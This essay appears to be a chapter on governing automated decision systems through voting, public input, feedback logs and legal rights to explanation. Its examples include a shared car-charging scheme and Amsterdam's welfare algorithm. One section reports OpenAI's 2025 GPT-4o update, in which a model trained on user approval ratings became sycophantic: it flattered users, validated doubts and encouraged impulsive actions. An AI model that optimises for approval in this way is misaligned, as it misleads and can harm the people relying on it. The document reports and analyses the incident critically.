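Suppose the operator offers to guarantee every household a minimum each night, and asks how large it should be. A usually does well under the present rule and wants no guarantee. B would like 1 kWh, C 4 and D 6. The operator could guarantee each household at most 7.5 kWh, a quarter of the supply.

The operator could take the mean of the answers, which is 2.75 kWh. But D can raise the mean to 3.125 by claiming to want 7.5, and B and C can respond with false claims of 0 and 7.5. The mean is then 3.75, only A is telling the truth, and no household can improve the result for itself by changing its answer again.

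The operator could instead take the third-lowest answer, which is 4. D gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is 4 whether D says 6 or 7.5. If D claimed less than 4, the minimum would fall, which D doesn't want. C already has the level it wants. A and B would prefer a lower minimum, but either of them can change the result only by claiming more than 4, which would raise it.

This rule resists exaggeration as long as each household has one preferred level and likes a minimum less the further it is from that level, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If a household lies about its preferred level, the result either stays the same or moves further from what the household wants. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that a family of rules based on ordered answers resists exaggeration in the same way.

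Four answers have no exact middle, so the operator could just as well take the second-lowest, which is 1. That rule also resists exaggeration. The third-lowest answer is the highest minimum that at least half the households would support, and the second-lowest is the highest that at least three quarters would support. Anyone who chooses between the rules after seeing the answers is in effect choosing the minimum, so the households should agree on the rule first. Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. D might need 6 kWh to reach the hospital, but its answer counts no more than a mild preference for 5.

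The four allocations compared earlier, with and without a 4 kWh guarantee, also differ in total value.

| D's agent reports | Minimum | Allocation to A, B, C and D (kWh) | Total value as reported (pence) | Total value if D's true figure is 28 (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pence | None | 12, 10, 8, 0 | 770 | 770 |
| 10 pence | 4 kWh | 12, 10, 4, 4 | 730 | 802 |
| 28 pence | None | 12, 10, 0, 8 | 834 | 834 |
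| 28 pence | 4 kWh | 12, 6, 4, 8 | 814 | 814 |

Based on the agents' original reports, the guarantee lowers the total from 770 to 730 pence. But D's electricity was worth 28 pence per kilowatt-hour, and at that value the guarantee adds 32 pence. If D's agent reports correctly, the guarantee costs 20 pence. The guarantee therefore works partly as insurance against agents' mistakes. The operator's records would not show this benefit, because they contain only what the agents reported.

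### Choices with no natural order

Many disputes involve options that can't be ordered from less to more. The households might have to choose between keeping the present rule, adding a guarantee and taking turns to go first. Even when the options are amounts, a household may not always prefer the one closer to its favourite. One that needs 5 kWh for a hospital trip might like a minimum of 6 kWh best but prefer a minimum of 0 to a minimum of 2, because 2 kWh would take electricity from its neighbours and still not be enough for the trip.

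In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick one winner from at least three options without using chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that any option can win and that voters may rank the options in any order. Under every such rule, either one voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

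The Borda count, for example, gives each voter's first choice two points, the second choice one and the last choice none.

| Household | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present rule | Guarantee | Taking turns |
| B | Present rule | Guarantee | Taking turns |
| C | Guarantee | Taking turns | Present rule |
| D | Taking turns | Guarantee | Present rule |

The guarantee wins with 5 points, against 4 for the present rule and 3 for taking turns. If A dishonestly ranks the guarantee last, all three options tie at 4 points. If a tie leaves the present rule in place, A gets its first choice.

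Voting is still useful. A had to know how the others would vote, and in a scheme with ten thousand households one dishonest vote would rarely change the result. The theorem also doesn't apply to the third-lowest rule, because single-peaked preferences exclude many of the possible rankings. An operator can therefore make honesty easier by asking about one amount at a time, provided the disagreement is about an amount.

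### Models that vote for people

People can vote on a guarantee once a year, but not on every decision a system makes. In WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, computer models voted on people's behalf. The researchers worked with a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped design the program that matches donations to recipients.

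Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and a program learned a model from these choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule, then choose whichever of the two represented them better. When a donation arrived, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants decided how much weight each group's models should have, and gave the charity's staff the most.

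Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident in their models, and that the process improved both food distribution and people's sense that the procedure was fair. It also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. A model that votes on thousands of donations is harder to use dishonestly than a single ballot, because a lie that helps its owner with one donation may work against them on the next. But the model can go out of date, and it will keep voting according to its owner's old views after they have changed their mind.

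*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, by Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, describes a more general version. The system learns to score, from 0 to 1, how desirable each party would find each combination of action and outcome. It predicts the outcomes of the possible actions, calculates each party's expected score, and combines the scores with a "compromise function". In two case studies, it made better decisions on several measures than systems that only predicted outcomes.

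The choice of compromise function can determine whether the guarantee is adopted. Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 without a guarantee, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 with one. The total is 2.6 without the guarantee and 2.5 with it, so the guarantee would be rejected under a function that maximises the total. It would be adopted under one that prioritises the worst-off household, because the lowest score rises from 0 to 0.5. The system built by Vineis and colleagues tries several functions and ranks them on measures that its user selects, which leaves the value judgment to the user. They also assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly, which is a large assumption when four households are competing over 30 kWh, and they leave strategic behaviour to later work.

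### Revising rules from records of behaviour

Some researchers revise rules using data on agents' behaviour, without asking anyone. In multiagent systems, a norm is a rule that the system enforces on its agents, often with penalties. Davide Dell'Anna and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), studied norms that prohibit something from when a condition holds until a deadline passes. Their method takes records of agents' behaviour, labelled by whether the system met its objective, and adjusts the norm to separate good behaviour from bad more accurately. In a traffic simulator, the revised norms did this significantly better than the originals.

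A similar method could work for the heating programs that all start at two in the morning. Suppose a norm limits each program to 3 kW for the first hour after the price drops, but the network overloads on nights when each draws 2.5 kW or more and does not when each draws 2 kW or less. The method would lower the limit to around 2 kW. That change might be wrong, because the overloads may have happened on cold nights when everyone used more power anyway.

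Data can show that a norm fails to achieve its objective, but not whether the objective is right. If the operator marks as "good" every night on which the network stayed within its limits, a norm that leaves the poorest homes cold could score perfectly. The people in those homes would have to report that they were cold, and someone would have to change how the nights are marked. Records are still useful between consultations, since they cover people who never answer surveys and can show which parts of a rule need attention.

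### Public input into the rules of language models

The largest experiments in combining people's views concern how language models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it.

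About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics. It was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. The researchers also shaped the public constitution, because they had to combine similar statements and decide which ones to leave out.

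OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the intended behaviour of its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

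The 80% figure may be too high, because OpenAI trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants could not raise subjects it had left out.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and tested which brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against people's explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read a million people's responses this way.

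OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, one adopted change clarified a passage that had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and notes that OpenAI, not the public it surveyed, makes the final decision.

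There are good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal. The participants judged single conversations, and nobody asked them to weigh erotica against children's safety or persuasive messages against large-scale manipulation. The exercise collected and combined their views and changed a rule, but OpenAI did not ask them about the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

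A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), went further into people's reasons by releasing the criteria that participants had rated or written, such as "Do not imply that people who are less well off are lazy". After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones for each prompt.

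The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the order of about 75% of the pairs. The criteria therefore match the group's combined preferences better than an individual's. This makes them useful for setting a shared default, but it is also a reason to let people adjust that default for themselves where this harms nobody else.

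The short version can also hide disagreement. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, and others wanted it to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked. The short version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. If an operator published only a summary like this, people in the minority couldn't tell whether anyone had heard them.

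Voting has the same weakness. In an earlier OpenAI grant programme, one team found that each of its sessions included a few people who strongly opposed restricting what AI assistants could answer, and majority votes produced results these people could not accept. Some teams therefore looked for proposals with strong support on both sides of a divide. This protects small groups better, but it can favour vague proposals, and the existing rule stays in place when there is no common ground.

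### Turning proposals into working changes

A proposal with wide support may still be hard to build. Schneiders and colleagues faced this problem with the 14 models of imagined agents that members of the public built in their Southampton workshops. Experts who reviewed the models judged whether the agents would work, suggested improvements, and listed what government and industry would need to provide.

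This gave first impressions of feasibility, but no working agent. Schneiders and colleagues now suggest giving each idea its own feasibility study, prototype and rounds of feedback, so that developers can test what is technically possible against what is ethically acceptable and what people need. They also think that people should take part throughout. Otherwise a Lego model may pass through several sets of experts and become an agent that the people who built the model would not recognise, and they would not be there to object.

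Even a simple request needs interpretation. "No car should be left empty" could mean a minimum of 1 kWh, enough electricity for the next day's journey, or priority for any household that went without the night before. A programmer given only that sentence will pick one, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard record of such choices. A log starts by describing the system before anyone gives feedback. Each entry records whom the developers asked and why, what they showed those people, what the people said, which changes the developers considered, and what effect the changes had. A final summary describes the system afterwards. An entry for the guarantee might read as follows.

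| Part of the entry | Example from the charging scheme |
|---|---|
| Who was asked, and why | All four households, after D complained of an empty car |
| What they saw | Last month's allocations and the present rule |
| What they said | Preferred minimums of 0, 1, 4 and 6 kWh |
| Changes considered | A 4 kWh minimum (adopted); equal shares (rejected, because A and B objected) |
| Effect on the stored requests | C falls from 8 to 4 kWh and D rises from 0 to 4; reported value falls from 770 to 730 pence |

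Such an entry lets C's household find out later why it lost 4 kWh. It also shows D that the operator considered equal shares and why it rejected them. Barker and colleagues think the reasons matter even more when developers decide to change nothing, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the developers considered a complaint and rejected it or never read it.

The three logs that practitioners filled in for the study show that the changes they make depend heavily on whom they ask. A national healthcare body developing a chatbot for people with asthma recorded advice from a clinician in both of its log entries, and none from patients. A sexual health service consulted patients and psychologists, and gave vulnerable people another way to provide their data. A streaming company responded to its users by adding a "like" button and recorded the effect as a better click-through rate, which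 doesn't show whether people were happier with what they watched.

All three practitioners interviewed expected one person to be responsible for each log, and two thought chasing colleagues for entries might be a nuisance. Barker and colleagues also propose wide access to the logs within the organisation, which would not help household D. A log for citizens would have to be readable from outside the organisation, with private details such as C's reported value removed.

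### Missing voices and late answers

The third-lowest rule stops D from gaining by exaggerating, but it doesn't account for missing answers. If D's household doesn't receive the survey, the answers are 0, 1 and 4, and the highest minimum that at least half of respondents would support falls from 4 kWh to 1. A survey sent through an app would miss people who rarely open it, and people whose car is always full have little reason to reply.

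A large sample can still leave out some of the people a rule affects. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. An operator can compare the people who answered with everyone the rule affects, then contact more people from underrepresented groups or give more weight to the few who replied. But three replies from night-shift workers can't represent all of them, however much weight each reply gets.

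Delay causes a different problem, which is that the operator can overcorrect. Suppose it raises the minimum by 1 kWh at the end of each week in which it reads complaints, and people stop complaining once they have 4 kWh. If it reads complaints in the week people make them, it will stop at 4 kWh. If complaints take two weeks to arrive, it will still be reading old ones after people have enough, and will continue to 6 kWh. A's and B's households may then complain, and by the time the operator reads their complaints, it may have a new problem in the other direction.

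Late feedback may also concern a system that no longer exists. Some of the responses that OpenAI's participants judged were produced before OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle unsafe requests. A rule may also be published before the models follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. The Spec is supposed to help people tell bugs from intended behaviour, but someone who notices a broken rule may not be able to tell whether the training failed or hasn't covered that rule yet. It would help to list the date when each new rule should take effect.

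### Approval as a target

Instead of using surveys, an operator could have its program learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that each household gives every morning. Suppose households give a thumbs-up when they receive all they asked for. The present rule would get two, from A and B. Serving the smallest requests first would get three, because D, B and C need only 28 kWh between them. A would receive the remaining 2 kWh, although its agent reported the highest value. A program that maximised thumbs-ups would choose this second rule, and the operator could report that satisfaction had risen by half even though the total reported value had fallen from 770 to 590 pence.

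OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more eager to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

To train a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably increased sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

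The checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. It did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but this did not prevent the release either.

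OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use, including users' feedback, had clearly shown that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings therefore contributed to the problem twice. They helped to train the model, and the trial that should have caught the fault relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to score well on them. Yet feedback from users also helped to reveal the fault within days, so the fault was not a good reason to ignore users. The people who found the model disturbing gave OpenAI different information from those who pressed thumbs-up.

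OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and be willing to block a release over concerns that are hard to measure, even when trials look good. The last change would probably have made the most difference in April, because the testers' doubts were OpenAI's only warning. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick rating, but it is still a kind of approval, and people can be satisfied for months with advice that harms them.

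### Checking that a change worked

People who change a system's rule first need to check whether the system follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 language models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's. The scores show that a model may not reliably follow the rules its developer writes, but they don't show which model behaved better, because the two companies' rules differ. Both companies have since replaced these models. In 2026 OpenAI released its own tests for the Model Spec and said that its current models still did not fully reflect the document.

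The charging operator has an easier task because its program follows the code exactly. To check that the 4 kWh minimum is in force, it can rerun last month's requests and confirm that every household that asked for 4 kWh or more receives at least 4 kWh. Counting empty cars would prove little, because the minimum rules them out. The households wanted the minimum so that people could make their journeys, so the operator should count the journeys they had to cancel.

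It also needs a comparison. Suppose cancelled journeys fall from 10 a week to 4 under the new rule, but also fall from 10 to 8 in a similar scheme that kept the old rule, perhaps because the weather improved. The guarantee then probably accounts for about four of the six journeys saved. If the operator chooses at random which streets get the new rule first, it can be more confident that nothing else explains the difference.

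When developers make several changes at once, it is hard to tell which ones caused the result. Barker and colleagues advise developers to try changes one at a time where they can. But the GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked good separately, so developers also need to test the combination. Changes can also work better together than alone. In a demonstration by Barker and colleagues, no single change raised an image program's score on difficult pictures from 34% to the required 50%, but two changes together raised it to 55%.

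The operator has to check each household separately to find out whether a change has harmed anyone else. The average allocation is 7.5 kWh both before and after the guarantee, because the four households always share 30 kWh. On the original reports, however, C loses 4 kWh, and once D's agent reports correctly, B loses 4 kWh instead. Because the supply is fixed, the households can't demand that a new rule leave everybody at least as well off every night, but they can agree beforehand how much any household may lose over a month and who may call for the old rule to return if someone loses more.

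Rerunning old requests can't show how people will respond to the guarantee. A household that doesn't need a charge may ask for 4 kWh anyway, because it is certain to get it. Suppose A's household is away and its agent still requests 4 kWh, while B, C and D ask for their usual amounts and D's agent reports 28 pence. C's household then ends up 2 kWh short, whereas B, C and D would all have had a full charge without A's request.

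## What obliges an operator to answer

Checks like these help only if the operator runs them and acts on the results. D's household could trace its empty car to the 10 pence, and all four households could agree on a guaranteed minimum, but the operator could still leave its program unchanged. Baldoni and colleagues propose a duty to give an account, but this would not oblige the operator to change the program, since it requires only explanations.

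A complaint has to get through six steps before it changes the system, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen for household D | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | D asks why it got nothing | D doesn't know that a program decided, or whom to ask |
| Disclosure | The operator reveals the rule, D's reported value and the threshold | The operator cites a trade secret or the neighbours' privacy |
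| Finding | D, or someone acting for it, shows what went wrong | The evidence is too thin, or describes a different calculation from the real one |
| Reply | The operator accepts the finding or says why it doesn't | D gets a standard letter that ignores the point |
| Remedy | The operator compensates D or changes the rule | The law requires only a reply |
| Appeal | An outside body decides and enforces its decision | The case takes years, or the order is too vague to enforce |

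A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, ran into several of these obstacles over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about how it had reached her score. The firm went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019, having told CK little more than that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting".

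That decision was final, and CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the firm had already explained enough, although the firm had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to provide. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK had won, but it only interpreted the law and left the Austrian court to decide the dispute.

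A right of appeal may be worth less than it seems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly.

### What counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers decisions that a program makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. If the decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent, they can also give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

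The CJEU reasoned that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, and concluded that they have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A firm can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or by describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of the program is no excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, and D's 20-pence threshold is an explanation of this kind.

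The word "actually" matters because an explanation that is easy to follow doesn't satisfy the law if it describes the wrong calculation. CK had reason to doubt what the firm told her. The firm showed her a score indicating very good credit, yet the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. If the Austrian court confirms this, the firm will have to explain the assessment that counted against her and why it differed from the one she saw.

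Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose its formula and the values it had assigned to CK. To verify the explanation, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after CK's. Such a list would reveal other people's data. The CJEU ruled that a firm must give material it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

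The authority would act much like the independent auditor who sees all four households' requests, and the operator could no longer end the matter by claiming a trade secret. But D would have to rely on the authority to check the explanation, and the quality of that check would depend heavily on the authority's time and skill.

D may not qualify, since one uncharged car might not count as a significant effect, though missing hospital appointments because of it might. The GDPR also requires organisations to state why they use people's data. The charging operator could answer "to allocate electricity" without saying why it serves the highest value first.

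The right also does not fit decisions that several organisations make together. An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, helps in one situation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's guide *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. By analogy, D might be able to demand an explanation of the 10 pence from the company behind its personal agent, because the operator relied on that figure. But the ruling connects one score to one decision. When ten thousand heating programs start at once, nobody has made a decision about the resulting peak in demand, so nobody is obliged to explain it.

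The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in summer 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

### When a person makes the final decision

An operator may be able to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve what the program recommends. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an AI system with a high-risk use listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right covers decisions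 with a human in the loop.

The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from the original date. This suggests that Article 86 has applied since August.

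In practice the right may be of little use until the end of 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no system is high-risk yet. They also include the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, and someone who doesn't know about a system is unlikely to ask for an explanation of it. A court may have to decide whether the right applies before these rules do.

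Even then, Article 86 would probably not help D. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, but Article 86 excludes that category. A program that shares out charging may not be a safety component anyway.

### Stronger duties towards workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 will give people who work through apps a right to a reply and a remedy, which most rights to an explanation leave out. A platform must tell workers what its automated systems take into account and explain decisions that these systems make or support. If a worker asks for a review of a decision, such as suspending their account, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can mean changing the system.

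Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a state does so, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company. The AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act itself does, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These rules took effect in February 2026. Since June, organisations have also had to acknowledge a complaint about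 their use of personal data within 30 days and tell the person the outcome. British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling on explanations but don't have to follow it.

| Law | Individual decision | Purpose of the system | Joint outcome of several operators' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if fully automated and significant | Only the purpose of using the data | Only where one company relies strongly on another's score |
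| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most listed high-risk uses, even if a person decides | Only the system's role in the decision | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, including decisions a system merely supports | Partly, through what the system takes into account and regular reviews of its effects | No, each platform answers for itself |
| UK rules | Yes, if significant and without meaningful human involvement | Only the purpose of using the data | No |

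All four apply to decisions about a particular person. They could help D learn about its 10 pence, but none gives the four households a right to know why the scheme ranks them by value, let alone to change it.

### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam gave people a say in a system's purpose before using it on them. The city wanted a program called Smart Check to identify applications for social assistance that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more fairly.

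The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the program learned from 3,400 earlier welfare investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score, which made it a good system by the usual standards of component explanation.

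In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people who received benefits or represented those who did. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council concluded that the city should stop. The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

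The city removed age and some other characteristics, and carried on. This answered the objection to the program's components, but not the council's main objection, which was to the program's purpose.

Tests in May 2022 showed that the program was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But such bias can be measured in more than one way, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculates four measures for the original model.

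| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. When the groups differ in how many applications really need investigation, closing one gap can widen another. City officials chose to equalise the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on values, so testing could not have settled it.

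The city then adjusted how much weight each past case had in training. For applicants of non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more to cases that had not. For Western applicants, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between the two groups in tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the program also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. But the city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the program appeared to outperform the old method and to flag fewer people wrongly,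 and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, as Lighthouse points out, the program had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended ending it. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

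The case is partly a success for citizen participation. People without technical training identified the danger of discrimination before testing revealed it, and they got some characteristics removed. But a politician chose to end the project only after its pilot had failed, 20 months after the council advised stopping. The elected city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

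Two findings never got a proper remedy. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Ending the pilot put those caseworkers back in charge of screening, and by 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The city would consult organisations representing benefit recipients until it had a replacement.

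A flagged applicant might also have had trouble using the GDPR. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that there was "no automated decision-making", because employees checked each flagged application and made the final decision. Article 86 would suit such a case better, since it doesn't depend on whether a person was involved.

### Participation without power

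Critics worry that participation can make a decision an organisation has already taken look legitimate. Amsterdam could record that it had consulted the people affected, even though it rejected their main recommendation. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the whole council had opposed the plan. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the paperwork that claimants face. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a program to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied. The city had invited comments on a fraud detector, so neither idea was really open for discussion.

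Amsterdam's difficulties went beyond this project. According to Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022), in *Rekenkamer kritisch*, the city's court of audit found that officials rarely explained why they had left residents out of plans, and that they consulted organisations instead of residents strikingly often.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. He may be right. A group that will reject every version of a system can't help its designers improve it, and a veto would have let the council block a program that might have treated some applicants better than the caseworkers did. But a refusal by the people affected is evidence about the system's purpose, and the city should have had to answer it with reasons instead of treating it as advice on which characteristics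 to leave out.

A more modest improvement is for operators to tell people honestly what they can influence. After a separate participation project in Amsterdam, IEAI (2025), a research brief, concluded that organisers need clear, transparent objectives so that participants know what to expect. The charging operator might tell households that they can choose the size of the minimum but not whether to have one, so that they can decide whether taking part is worth their time.

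Participation can also shift work onto citizens. If ten thousand households each spend ten minutes a month checking their allocations, together they do nearly 1,700 hours of work, about as much as ten full-time employees. An operator that relies on this can cut its own testing, and may then treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing is wrong. Households should be able to check the system, but the operator should have to test it first and publish the results.

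### Acting without the operator's consent

People who get no useful reply often find other ways to respond. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases in which people without control over an algorithmic system tried to reduce the harm it did. It sorts the 169 responses in these cases into nine types and links them to three broad strategies.

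The first strategy is to protect oneself or others within the system. Some Booking.com users thought its program inflated hotel ratings, so they entered lower scores to compensate. This could not bring a rating below 2.5, the lowest the program could produce.

A second way to oblige an operator to answer is to pressure whoever controls the system, through lawsuits, complaints, publicity or refusal to cooperate. Students and teachers protested when an algorithm set A-level exam results, and teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades. Business owners sent almost 700 reports about Yelp to the US Federal Trade Commission.

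People can also strengthen their position before they act. San Diego residents feared that proposed "smart" streetlights would be used for surveillance. They studied documents about the streetlights and used what they learned in arguments to city officials. Delivery workers in China formed online groups to share ways of coping with their platforms.

One action can serve several of these aims. Uber and Lyft drivers who thought their pay was too low turned off their apps at the same time, which made drivers look scarce and pushed up fares. This protected the drivers' incomes and put pressure on the companies, though passengers presumably paid the higher fares.

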